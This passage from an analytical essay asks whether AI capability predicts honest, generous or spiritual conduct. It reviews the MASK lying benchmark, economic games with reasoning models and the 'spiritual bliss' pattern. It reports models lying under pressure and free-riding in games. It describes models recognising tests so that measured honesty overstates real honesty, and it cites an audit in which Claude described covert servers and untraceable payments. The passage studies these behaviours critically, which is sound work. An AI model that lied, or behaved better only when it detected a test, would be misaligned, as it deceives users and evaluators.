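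The advantage shrank but didn't disappear when participants were told who had written each reply. In the third experiment, it was 0.83 points without labels and 0.38 with them. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) similarly reports that people rated AI texts higher than human ones, by 0.50 standard deviations for cognitive empathy and 0.34 for motivational empathy (roughly, the wish to help). If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen AI text would score higher than a randomly chosen human one about 64% of the time for cognitive empathy and 59% for motivational empathy.

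The comparison was a little unfair to the crisis volunteers, who normally talk to callers on the phone. Here they had to write to imaginary people, who couldn't answer questions. The judges were also bystanders. Ovsyannikova and colleagues describe an earlier study in which correctly labelled replies from AI and from humans made the recipients feel equally heard, so people who need comfort may not always experience the advantage that bystanders see in AI replies.

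Even so, matching a human reply is an achievement, and could matter a great deal to someone who is awake and miserable at four in the morning. A model doesn't get tired of listening, as a volunteer might at the end of a long shift. AI can clearly express compassion well, if that is all we want to know.

These experiments don't show that more capable models are more compassionate, because each tests only whether readers prefer AI writing to human writing. They also can't show that GPT-4 itself has any compassion, because participants had only the words of a reply from which to judge whether it reflected the writer's feelings, whether it was compassionate and whether it was impersonal.

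### Reading kindness into intelligence

People may also be inclined to see motives that aren't there. Myers and Everett, whose participants expected a more intelligent agent to be a more moral one, also measured how this affects trust. Participants rated either the man, Tom, or the AI, OmegaAI, on a seven-point scale before and after the breakthrough in intelligence. The average changes were roughly these:

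| Rating | Tom | OmegaAI |
|---|---|---|
| Understands right and wrong | +2.4 | +2.5 |
| Wants to act morally | +0.8 | +1.8 |
| Trustworthy | +0.2 | +2.0 |
| Dangerous | +0.5 | −0.4 |

Participants expected the upgrade to improve moral understanding about equally in Tom and the machine, but it clearly increased their trust only in the machine. Tom's small gain in trust could have been chance. This is surprising, because we have more reason to expect good motives in a clever man, who grew up among other people and depends on them, than in a machine that we know only to be clever.

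The results for danger were less consistent. The reduction for OmegaAI was small and the evidence for it was weak, and in some of the other studies people thought greater intelligence made an AI more dangerous. They may have been weighing a cleverer machine's greater ability to do harm against their assumption that it would be less inclined to.

Motives mattered more for trust than understanding did. In the last study, Myers and Everett asked directly what the upgrade would change. People who expected a bigger improvement in motives also expected a bigger gain in trustworthiness. When the researchers controlled for expected motives, people who expected more moral understanding trusted the agent slightly less. This makes sense, because someone who understands exactly what would hurt you and doesn't care is alarming.

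When people read that an agent had become more moral, they also rated it as more intelligent, and this inference was stronger than the one from intelligence to morality. The halo effect, a general goodwill towards anything impressive, could explain some of this. Myers and Everett doubt that it explains everything, because the effects differed between Tom and OmegaAI and between understanding and motives. Their participants were mostly British and read descriptions of an imaginary AI, so people elsewhere, or people who use a real AI every day, might react differently.

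These findings are a reason to be careful with ratings of AI compassion. A reply that picks out exactly what is upsetting about a bereavement shows skill, and readers may take that skill as a sign of caring. This could happen even when they don't know a machine wrote the reply, since people made the same inference about Tom. Nobody has shown that this explains GPT-4's high ratings. To test it, researchers could write replies that are equally warm but differ in how perceptive they are, and see whether people rate the more perceptive ones as more caring.

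Learning that a reply came from AI made readers rate it as less compassionate. But if people judge a machine's motives partly by its intelligence, AI will probably seem kinder as it becomes more capable, whether or not it is. Myers and Everett worry that the public could then be less inclined to demand safety training, which they think is mostly responsible for the good behaviour people see.

### What an answer reveals

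A model's answers to moral questions are good evidence of its moral knowledge and how well it can express it. Bad answers can be especially informative. If a model doesn't identify mocking an amputee as cruel, we shouldn't rely on it to avoid cruelty.

Good answers reveal much less about motives, because different systems could give them. One might care about people, another might have learned that its trainers reward kind words, and a third might predict what a kind person would write without any aim of its own. All three could tell a widower that they are sorry for his loss, get full marks on ETHICS and argue from universal principles. Asking more questions of the same kind won't distinguish between them, because none of them has to give anything up to answer well.

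## Honesty, generosity and cooperation of AI models in controlled tests

Researchers can test a model's conduct by giving it a reason to behave badly, such as an employer who wants it to lie, or points it could keep for itself. The temptation is artificial, since a model can't spend points, but it makes these tests more informative than a questionnaire.

### Lying and being wrong

A model that says Sydney is the capital of Australia may be lying or may just be wrong. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) designed a test to distinguish the two. They define a lie as a statement that contradicts the model's beliefs and is intended to make someone else believe it. They therefore judge honesty by whether a model's statements match its beliefs, and accuracy by whether those beliefs match the facts.

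It's debatable whether language models have beliefs, but this test defines a model's belief as whatever it says consistently when nobody is pressuring it. One item concerns whether the poverty rate in the United States was above 5% in 2020 (it was 11.4%). The researchers ask the model about this three times in neutral terms, then ask two indirect questions to check that its answers are consistent. Separately, they give it a reason to say something false, for example by asking for a press statement from a campaign that wants poverty to look rare. Another model identifies what each reply claims. If the first model believes that the rate was above 5% but writes that it wasn't, the test counts that as a lie.

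A model that refuses or dodges the question hasn't lied by this standard, and neither has one with no consistent belief. These are some of the results from 1,500 items:

| Model | How often it lied |
|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 63% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 54% |
| o3-mini | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 45% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27% |

Ren and colleagues also found that, across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate but also to lie more. Training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty.

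A reader of the LessWrong post on *The MASK Benchmark* argued that part of the second correlation may come from the scoring. Suppose two models both lie half the time when they have a consistent belief. If the smaller one has consistent beliefs on 60% of the items and the larger one on 90%, they will lie on 30% and 45% of all items, although neither is more dishonest. Larger models did have consistent beliefs more often. In a footnote to the post, the researchers say that other ways of scoring honesty gave slightly weaker but still negative correlations. They are confident that honesty doesn't improve with scale, but not that it gets worse.

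The test also measures obedience, because the pressure often comes from someone who has asked for the lie. A press officer who misleads journalists on his boss's orders is still lying, but we would judge him differently from a man who lies to enrich himself. The models seem to have recognised that they were lying. When the researchers took GPT-4o out of its role and asked whether it had lied, its answers matched the researchers' labels 84% of the time.

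### Are newer models more honest?

Results from 2026 don't show a general improvement in honesty. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises a similar experiment, in which neither greater scale nor stronger reasoning guaranteed honesty. Models of similar size and accuracy from different families differed widely in honesty. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was honest in 88% of MASK scenarios, while the Code World Model, a system for programming, was honest in about 45%, much like the other models compared.

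Tests of GPT-5's honesty have given conflicting results. It scored high on the honesty benchmark MASK in *Lies We Can See* (2026), which compared 12 models that can process images. But in *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026), which tested models in Dutch for government use, GPT-5 had the best score for factuality (0.76) and the worst for honesty (0.14). The older GPT-4o scored 0.43 for honesty. Neither of GPT-5's honesty scores is enough on its own to call it honest or dishonest. *Lies We Can See* also had the models play a game in which one player has to deceive the others. GPT-5's win rate in that role was about average, so a high honesty score doesn't mean that a model is bad at deception.

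A model can also become more honest without learning anything new. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that adjusting the internal activity of Llama 3.3 70B raised its honesty on MASK from 54% to 81%. Ren and colleagues raised the honesty of two old Llama models by about 12 and 9 percentage points just by telling them to be honest.

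### Choosing between self and others

*Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (Andric, 2025) tested the generosity of 24 models with 17 dilemmas, each offering a selfish option and an altruistic one. In one, a friend with a free Saturday can either relax or help a neighbour move house. In another, someone dividing $10 anonymously can keep all of it or give away half. The models had to answer with a single letter. Andric had first tried dilemmas with a balanced third option, but every model chose it every time.

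On average, the models chose the altruistic option 66% of the time. Mistral Nemo did so least often (48%) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet most often (85%). The models also rated themselves on 15 statements about how much they value and encourage helping others. Their average rating was 5.65 out of 7, which Andric converts to 77.5%, about 12 points above their 66% rate of altruistic choices.

This gap is hard to interpret because the 77.5% self-rating measures how strongly the models agreed with statements about generosity, not how often they expected to be generous. Comparing models with each other is more useful. Grok 4 Fast rated itself at 89% and chose the altruistic option 56% of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated itself at 81% and chose it more often.

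Andric also adapted the implicit association test, which in people uses reaction times to detect attitudes they may not admit to. The models had to sort words such as "generous" and "greedy" into "self-interest" and "other-interest". All 24 associated the good words with helping others, but the strength of this association was not significantly correlated with their choices (r = 0.22, 95% confidence interval −0.19 to 0.57). With only 24 models, the study could easily have missed a moderate correlation. But the task is close to a vocabulary test, so we shouldn't expect it to predict much.

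Newer models weren't consistently more altruistic. GPT-5.1 made the altruistic choice more often than GPT-4o (77% vs. 71%), but Claude Opus 4.5 (65%) made it much less often than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Gemini 3 Pro (64%) made it less often than Gemini 2.5 Pro (77%). Larger models weren't reliably more altruistic either. The gpt-oss-120b model, which did very well on MASK, made the altruistic choice only 48% of the time, compared with 60% for the smaller gpt-oss-20b.

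These differences may not mean much. With 17 dilemmas, consistently changing one answer moves a model's score by about six points. Andric also had the models advise a friend, which made them less evasive but meant they were being generous with the friend's money. The altruistic option also isn't always the wise one, so a model with better judgement could get a lower score. For example, one dilemma is whether to swim out to a drowning stranger or wait for help, and lifeguards tell untrained people not to swim out.

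### Reasoning models in economic games

Since late 2024, companies have released reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. This makes them much better at mathematics and programming. If better reasoning led to better conduct, these models would also treat others better.

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, found the opposite. One of their tests was a public goods game with four players, who each start with 100 points and either keep them or contribute them to a group project. The project doubles the contributions and divides them equally among all four players. A player who contributes 100 points gets back 50, and each of the others gets 50 too. If everyone contributes, each player ends up with 200 points, but any one of them would do better by keeping their 100 and sharing in what the others give.

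GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered straight away. When it had to reason in five or six steps first, it contributed far less often, and with 15 steps it contributed only 33% of the time. Asking it to reflect on its first answer had a similar effect.

The researchers then compared models from four companies with and without reasoning. The table also covers a single round of the prisoner's dilemma and the dictator game, in which the model had 100 points to share.

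| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Cooperated in prisoner's dilemma | Contributed to public good | Average share given away |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% | 50% → 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% | 47% → 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% | 49% → 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → extended thinking | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% | 41% → 32% |

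The drop was enormous for OpenAI's and Google's models. But Claude nearly always cooperated either way, and DeepSeek-V3 seldom did even without reasoning.

Groups earned less when their members acted selfishly. Over ten rounds of the public goods game, groups of four GPT-4o players earned an average of 3,932 points, compared with 740 for groups of four o1 players. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by free-riding on their contributions, and GPT-4o gradually contributed less.

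In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven copies of a model played a longer game of 15 rounds. In each round, every player got 20 tokens and chose how many to contribute. The game multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and divided the total equally among the group. If all seven players were in one group, each got back only about 0.23 tokens (1.6/7) for every token they gave. Players could also join a group whose members could spend their own tokens to reward or punish each other.

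| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | How often it gave 5 or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

People in the experiment that inspired this one gave 18.3 on average. Llama matched them, while every reasoning model gave less than every ordinary one. But all the reasoning models came from OpenAI, so the result may reflect how one company trained them. o3-mini also gave more as it reasoned more, which is evidence against the idea that reasoning reduces giving. That evidence is weak too, because the researchers ran the high setting only once and its behaviour was unstable.

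### Results that go the other way

The most extensive later comparison found that reasoning had almost no effect on cooperation. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven companies on 38 games. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39% or 40% of the time whether or not it reasoned first. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without reasoning and 26.5% with it.

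Cooperation rates differed far more between some models, at 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano and 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The models performed much more alike in games that tested coordination and strategy. Who developed a model was a better predictor of its cooperation than its size, its generation or whether it reasoned. But cooperation could still change a great deal between models from the same developer. Among OpenAI's small models, it fell from 50% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8% to 57%.

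The last round is the most revealing, because a player who defects then can't be punished for it later. People usually cooperate 10–20% of the time in that round, while Claude Opus 4.6 did so 57% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to the ninth round but never in the tenth and last. Cooperating when cheating is safe comes close to trustworthiness in the strict sense, and Affonso thinks the Claude models may value cooperation for itself. But he accepts that they may not have been inclined to work out that the last round is different.

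Affonso also suggests that cooperation grows with capability, since the larger Claude models cooperated about 70% of the time and the small Haiku about 40%. But the small models mostly played each other, while the largest played only against simple programmed strategies, and this difference in partners could account for the entire gap. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after its partner had cooperated and 4.5% after its partner had defected. A player that responded this way would cooperate 71% of the time with partners who cooperated in 75% of rounds, but only 40% of the time with partners who cooperated in 40% of rounds.

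Other recent models also respond to how their partner plays. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), the partner's strategy had a very large effect on whether Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated. It tended to affect them more than it affected models without reasoning. Adapting to a partner is sensible, but a purely selfish player would do it too.

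Reasoning seems to make AI models more honest. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models dilemmas in which telling the truth means losing something. In one, a manager praises an employee for a colleague's analysis, and the employee would lose a raise of anywhere from $1,000 to $100,000 by correcting the mistake. The models favoured honesty about 80% of the time when they had to choose immediately. They favoured it more often when they reasoned first, and longer reasoning generally helped more.

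The reasoning often read like a balanced list of pros and cons. Another model that saw only this reasoning could predict honest decisions 97% of the time, but dishonest ones only 53%, close to chance. Yuan and colleagues think honest answers are more stable, so almost any disturbance tends to push a model towards them. For instance, rewording a question changed dishonest answers much more often than honest ones.

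Some of that asymmetry would appear even if reasoning had no effect on honesty. A model that ignored its first answer and chose again, with an 80% chance of honesty each time, would reverse 80% of its dishonest answers and only 20% of its honest ones. Its overall honesty would stay at 80%, because 16 in every 100 answers would change in each direction. Reasoning raised the overall rate, so it must have done more than change answers at random. However, the models were only recommending honesty, and someone else would have lost the raise.

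### Why might reasoning reduce cooperation?

One explanation is that reasoning reveals the selfish solution, since anyone who does the arithmetic for a single round will see that keeping the points earns more. The GPT-4o experiment supports this, because the model and its training stayed the same and only the number of reasoning steps changed. But the arithmetic doesn't establish that earning points is the aim. In one trial, GPT-4o's plan for its reasoning ended with a step to "ensure self-interest", though nobody had asked for this.

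The models may recognise the prisoner's dilemma as a textbook exercise and give the answer that an economics lecturer would mark as correct. If so, free-riding need not show selfishness, just as bankrupting a relative at Monopoly need not show greed. The models' explanations for free-riding often appealed to game theory, which fits this account. However, when Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also presented their game to o1-mini and Llama as a story, the two models behaved much as before.

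The way a game is presented also affects how models play in other experiments. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which GPT-3.5's play depended heavily on who the other player was, such as a casual friend or a diplomatic partner. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), cooperation in a public goods game fell faster in Vietnamese than in English. It's also hard to see a stable character in Llama 3.3 70B's results across studies. The model was very generous in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, and in *The Memory Curse* (2026) it cooperated in every round of the prisoner's dilemma when it played without reasoning. But in Affonso's games it cooperated only 14% of the time after its partner had cooperated, and 22% after its partner had defected.

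A third explanation is that the models' post-training differs. Developers reward reasoning models for solving problems that have a correct answer, which may teach them to seek the highest score in any task. GPT-4o and o1 were trained separately, as were the two DeepSeek models. But extended thinking in Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a setting that users can switch on, and doing so hardly reduced the model's cooperation. Affonso's results for Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash follow the same pattern. This suggests that much of the gap between GPT-4o and o1 came from their training, although the step-by-step experiment shows that reasoning can also reduce cooperation by itself. Whether reasoning has this effect probably depends on what the model was trained to aim for.

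### When a model recognises a test

AI models can often detect that they are being tested, which makes all these results harder to interpret. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human judges.

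A model that recognises tests could look better than it is. Suppose that a model lies 10% of the time when it recognises a test and 40% of the time when it doesn't. If it recognises 30% of tests, researchers will find that it lies 31% of the time. If a more capable version has the same habits but recognises 90% of tests, they will find that it lies only 13% of the time. The new model would seem much more honest, although it would deceive users just as often. Test recognition alone could therefore produce a correlation between capability and good conduct.

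Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse. If it interprets a request for a false press release as fiction, it may treat the request as harmless and comply. Ren and colleagues therefore avoided names like "John Doe" and "ABC Company", which suggest that no real person will read the answer. Economic games are hard to disguise, and Li and Shirado's instructions began by telling each model that it was participating in a study. A model that keeps 100 worthless points in a study may or may not share real money.

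Scale Labs bases its MASK leaderboard on a private set of questions, which prevents developers from training a model on the answers. But a model can still recognise that it is being tested, even if it has never seen the questions. A better check is to give a model the same temptation in an obviously artificial form and in a realistic one. If its behaviour changes, the artificial test is a poor guide to how it behaves in realistic situations.

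### What predicts conduct best?

A model's capability poorly predicts how honest, generous or cooperative it will be. More capable models tend to know more facts but not to lie less, and models with similar strategic skill range from cooperating dependably to defecting almost unconditionally. Whether a model reasons is little better as a predictor, because reasoning reduced cooperation in some models, barely changed it in others and made recommendations more honest.

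Post-training is the best candidate explanation, though most of the evidence from these tests is indirect. Affonso found that the developer mattered most, but developers also differ in their pretraining text and in much else. Andric found no significant differences between developers in altruism, perhaps because he tested at most seven models from each. The strongest support comes from the emergent misalignment experiments, in which a small amount of extra training changed a model's conduct but left most of its skill intact.

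A developer's reputation is an unreliable guide to how its next model will behave. GPT-5 Nano, a newer model from the same developer as GPT-4o Mini, almost never cooperated in Affonso's games. A company that was happy with GPT-4o Mini as a negotiator would need to test GPT-5 Nano in that job before switching to it.

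## Spiritual insight in contemplative people and spiritual talk in AI

People who expect superintelligence to be kind often expect it to be spiritually deep too. Contemplative traditions have views on where this depth comes from, and psychologists have tested a few of them. AI developers have found that some language models drift into talking about cosmic unity without anyone raising the subject.

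### What Buddhists and Christians claim

Buddhists generally teach that people suffer partly because they believe in a self that owns their thoughts and stays the same throughout their lives. Insight means seeing directly that no such self exists. Buddhists expect someone who has seen this to cling less to possessions and status, and to become more compassionate, because the difference between their own suffering and other people's seems less important. Traditional training for this insight includes ethical conduct and meditation as well as study.

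Cleverness isn't enough for spiritual insight, and in some stories it isn't needed. A monk called Cūḷapanthaka is so slow that he can't memorise one verse in four months, and his more gifted brother tells him to leave the monastery. The Buddha gives him a clean cloth and tells him to keep rubbing it. As he watches it get dirty, he understands that nothing stays the same and reaches enlightenment. But Buddhists also value learning. *The limited prosocial effects of meditation* (Kreplin, Farias and Brazil, 2018) cites scholars who say that most forms of Buddhism value the study of scripture more highly than meditation.

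The eighth-century monk Śāntideva argued that insight gives people a reason for compassion. If no self lasts, the person who will have my toothache next week isn't strictly me, yet I still go to the dentist for that person's sake. So a pain doesn't have to be mine for me to have a reason to prevent it, and I have the same reason to prevent a stranger's. But someone who accepted that no self lasts could instead stop going to the dentist. Buddhist training makes that less likely because it includes direct practice in compassion, but then the compassion doesn't come from insight alone.

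In *Will Superintelligence Lead to Spiritual Enhancement?*, the Christian theologian Peters argues that love, not intelligence, directs people towards God, their neighbours and the common good. He therefore denies that using technology to make ourselves more intelligent would count as spiritual advance. We would advance spiritually only if we used our intelligence to love God and our neighbours. St Paul similarly writes in his first letter to the Corinthians that someone who understands all mysteries but has no love is nothing.

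Buddhists think a particular kind of understanding goes with compassion, while Peters thinks love has to guide understanding from the start. Neither view gives a reason to expect a machine to become compassionate just by getting better at mathematics.

### Intelligence and religiosity

Researchers have no accepted test of spiritual insight, so they can't say how it correlates with intelligence. They have often measured religiosity instead. In 2013 Miron Zuckerman and colleagues combined 63 studies and found a correlation of −0.24 between intelligence and religiosity. In 2022 Florian Dürlinger and Jakob Pietschnig combined a larger set of studies, with more than 200,000 people, and found −0.14. At a correlation of −0.14, the more intelligent of two randomly chosen people would be the more religious about 46% of the time.

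This is evidence against the idea that intelligence leads people to religious faith, but we can learn very little about insight from it. The questionnaires mostly measure belief in God and how often people pray or attend services. A Buddhist who has meditated for thirty years but doesn't believe in a creator could score lower than a shopkeeper who goes to church every Sunday because his customers do. Most of the studies also come from Western countries, where intelligent people may be more willing to give up the religion they grew up with.

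### Does meditation make people kinder?

If contemplative training increases compassion, experiments should be able to detect it. Kreplin and colleagues combined randomised trials that compared healthy adults who meditated with others who were on a waiting list (a passive control group) or did something else, such as watching a nature video (an active one). They found a modest overall benefit (r = 0.26, where r is the correlation between being in the meditation group and having a better score). The average effects on aggression and prejudice were only 0.11 each, and could easily have been chance. The effect on compassion was larger:

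| Studies of compassion | Average effect (r) | Lower end of the 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| Passive control group | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Active control group | 0.37 | −0.04 |
| Meditation teacher was an author of the study | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| Another teacher, or recorded or written instructions | 0.26 | −0.07 |

An r of 0.36 is equivalent to a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations between two groups of equal size, which is large.

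The average effect on compassion was almost the same in studies with active control groups as in those with passive ones, so Kreplin and colleagues' conclusion that compassion increased only in the latter is misleading. There were too few studies with active control groups to rule out chance, but that isn't evidence that a nature video works as well as meditation. It is also unclear whether having a study's author as the teacher matters. An enthusiastic author might teach better or unintentionally bias the results, but the gap between 0.42 and 0.26 was small enough that it could be due to chance.

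Their other criticisms are more serious. They rated 61% of the studies as weak and none as strong. Only one study compared how much the meditators and the control group expected to benefit, and the meditators expected more. Many of the compassion studies also relied mainly on a scale of *self*-compassion, which measures how kindly people treat themselves. Someone could improve on that scale without becoming kinder to other people.

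A few experiments have measured behavior. In 2013 Paul Condon and colleagues had an actor on crutches walk into a full waiting room and recorded whether participants offered her their seat. About half of those who had taken an eight-week meditation course did so, compared with about one in six of those on the waiting list. Such behavior is much better evidence of compassion than a questionnaire, but the study had only about 40 participants and no active control group.

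So meditation may well make people somewhat more compassionate, but these courses were mostly too short and secular to test the traditional claim about insight. Kreplin and colleagues give the example of a sniper who is fully mindful of his body and thoughts as he pulls the trigger. He has the attention that meditation trains, but not the ethics that Buddhists teach alongside it.

### Monks who deny the self

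In 2018 Shaun Nichols and colleagues published a study of Tibetan monks, who had much longer training. They compared the monks with lay Buddhists from Tibet and Bhutan, with Hindus and with Westerners. The monks denied most strongly that a person has a self that continues over time. Nichols and colleagues expected them to be less afraid of death and more generous as a result. Parfit, after all, had come to a similar view by argument alone, and wrote that it made him less troubled by his own death and more concerned about other people.

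The monks were more afraid of death than any other group, and especially afraid of ceasing to exist. They were also the least willing to give up a slightly longer life so that someone else could live longer.

This is striking evidence that people can sincerely hold a doctrine without it changing how they feel. It is weaker evidence against the Buddhist claim itself, because the monks had mostly studied texts and weren't advanced meditators. A defender of the claim can say they believed there is no self but hadn't yet perceived this directly. The generosity question was also hypothetical, and monks who regard human life as a rare chance to practise may have valued extra months more than other people did. Still, if someone can spend years in a monastery and learn a doctrine without being changed by it, we should be cautious about attributing spiritual insight to an AI that has only read about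 it.

### Misconduct by respected teachers

Some people widely admired for their insight have treated others very badly. Sogyal Rinpoche wrote *The Tibetan Book of Living and Dying*, which sold millions of copies, and founded Rigpa, an international network of Buddhist centres. In 2018, lawyers investigating at Rigpa's request concluded that he had seriously abused some of his students physically, sexually and emotionally. Jean Vanier, a Catholic, founded L'Arche, a network of communities where people with and without intellectual disabilities live together. In 2020, the year after he died, an inquiry commissioned by L'Arche reported that he had sexually exploited at least six women, some of whom had sought his spiritual guidance.

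Cases like these show that a person can speak eloquently about compassion, and even do good works for a lifetime, while exploiting others. They don't show how common such behaviour is. To find that out, researchers would need to compare spiritual teachers with people who have similar power over others, such as doctors and professors.

These men may never have had real insight, but their students, often intelligent people who knew them for years, couldn't tell. If insight only counts as real when the person behaves well, then insight leads to good behaviour by definition, much as with Socrates and the doctor who smokes. We then can't use the claim to pick out trustworthy teachers in advance.

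### The "spiritual bliss" pattern

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a system card, a report on how the model had behaved in tests. In one experiment, researchers connected two copies of the model and gave them very little instruction, such as "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of the conversations, the copies soon began to discuss consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by the thirtieth turn most conversations had turned to cosmic unity or collective consciousness, often with Sanskrit words, emojis or blank messages that represented silence.

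Anthropic calls this the "spiritual bliss" attractor, a state that conversations tend to end up in. The models used the word "consciousness" in every one of 200 such conversations, about 96 times each on average. One conversation contained 2,725 spiral emojis. The models often touched on Buddhist themes but almost never mentioned supernatural beings. Anthropic says it hadn't deliberately trained the model to do any of this.

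The pattern also appeared in about 13% of the longer conversations in which an automated auditor gave the model a task or role, sometimes a harmful one. In one conversation where the auditor was trying to draw out dangerous behaviour, Claude began by describing a secret network with hidden servers, untraceable payments and dead drops, and ended by writing about a "gateless gate" and a "pathless path". The beginning is much more relevant to whether we should trust the model than the ending, which on its own might make the model seem enlightened.

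When the copies could end the conversation at any time, they usually did so after about seven turns. They still discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but stopped before reaching any apparent bliss.

### Why it might happen

Nobody has established the cause. Bowman and Fish, who work at Anthropic and had seen the pattern in their own experiments, discuss possible explanations in *Claude Finds God*. They find plausible the blogger Scott Alexander's idea that post-training gave Claude a persona that tends slightly to steer conversations in a warm, curious direction. A human user would usually change the subject, but a second copy of Claude has the same tendency and amplifies it.

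To illustrate how strong this effect could be, suppose that each message is 10% more spiritual than the one before (the numbers here are invented). The tone would be about twice as spiritual after seven messages (1.1⁷ ≈ 1.9) and about 117 times as spiritual after fifty (1.1⁵⁰ ≈ 117). If a tendency to make jokes grew by only 5% per message, it would be about 11 times as strong after fifty. So even if the two tendencies started out equal, the spiritual one would end up about ten times stronger. This fits Fish's guess that the model has many such tendencies and that the spiritual one is slightly stronger than the rest. It also fits the finding that conversations of seven turns didn't get very far toward spiritual talk.

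The conversations eventually become calm and almost empty, which simple amplification doesn't explain, since it would make them more and more excited. Bowman compares this change with descriptions of deep meditation, in which intense joy gives way to stillness, though he suspects that the resemblance is a coincidence or reflects something more general. The training data may explain it, since people who write about mystical experiences often say that words fail them at the end. Bowman also says the models tend to reach a natural stopping point and express gratitude before they drift into bliss. They had no way to leave, so some of the silence may come from continuing a conversation that had already finished.

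The training data certainly contains plenty of spiritual material. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) examines earlier conversations in which Claude drew on Hinduism, Gnosticism, Theosophy, Celtic mythology and many other traditions. Much in those conversations depended on the human interviewer, and in one case Claude took the name "Claude-Maitreya", after the future Buddha. In their own experiments, Bowman and Fish were surprised by how little steering the pattern needed.

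Self-reference may also contribute to the bliss pattern. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) reports that GPT, Claude and Gemini models claimed to have experiences when prompts kept directing their attention to their own processing, and compares this with the bliss pattern. Two chatbots with nothing else to discuss are likely to talk about being chatbots, which would have a similar effect to those prompts.

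None of these explanations requires the model to have understood anything about reality. They don't rule out such understanding, but they leave little reason to treat the bliss as evidence of it. Thompson is more hopeful. In his newsletter, *The Memo* (2025), he links the pattern to a stage beyond work and the search for meaning, and he thinks superintelligence is well placed to help people explore that stage.

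### Do later models do it?

Some AI models, not only Anthropic's, turn to spiritual talk when they converse with copies of themselves. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) had seven models do this for 60 messages, starting with "Hello!". Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached the spiritual stage in the first half and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly didn't reach it. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify the conversations, including its own, but the spiritual ones also stood out in a separate analysis of the text.

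Capability doesn't explain which models reach the spiritual stage. Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models, reached it, while Grok 4.3 didn't. *Section 5*, an online summary of Anthropic's welfare assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, lists less spiritual behaviour than in Anthropic's earlier and less capable models. Anthropic may have trained the newer model differently, so this doesn't show that greater capability reduces spiritual talk. But it is hard to see the bliss as a result of greater intelligence.

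### Contemplative AI

Some researchers want to give AI contemplative insight on purpose. Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues (2025), in *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment*, propose four principles, mostly from Buddhism. Mindfulness is continuous awareness of one's own mental processes, which might let an AI notice a harmful aim before acting on it. Emptiness is recognizing that goals and beliefs are provisional. Non-duality means not treating oneself as fundamentally separate from others, and boundless care is concern for the suffering of all beings. The researchers suggest building these principles into an AI's basic design, putting them in a written constitution or rewarding reasoning that reflects them.

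They illustrate the idea with a climber so obsessed with reaching the top of Everest that he steps over an injured man. They argue that if he were fully present, he couldn't dismiss the man's suffering so easily. Similarly, a "present" paperclip maximiser would be less likely to override human needs, provided that its objective already included them. The argument depends mostly on that condition, because a machine whose objective left out human needs could pay full attention to an injured climber and still treat him only as an obstacle.

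Emptiness has a similar limitation, because an AI that holds all its goals lightly would hold kind goals lightly too. Laukkonen and colleagues sensibly rely on boundless care to keep such an AI benevolent, but this means they add compassion separately instead of deriving it from the insight.

They tested the principles by adding instructions to 100 potentially harmful requests and giving them to GPT-4o. The effect size in this table is the gain over the unmodified requests, divided by the typical (pooled) standard deviation of the scores. For all four principles together, it is

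(74.71 − 59.42) / √((17.04² + 14.86²) / 2) ≈ 0.96.

| Instructions added | Average score out of 100 | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4 | |
| Emptiness | 64.7 | 0.33 |
| Reflect on your assumptions first | 68.9 | 0.58 |
| Mindfulness | 69.4 | 0.62 |
| Non-duality | 71.3 | 0.72 |
| Boundless care | 71.6 | 0.77 |
| All four principles | 74.7 | 0.96 |

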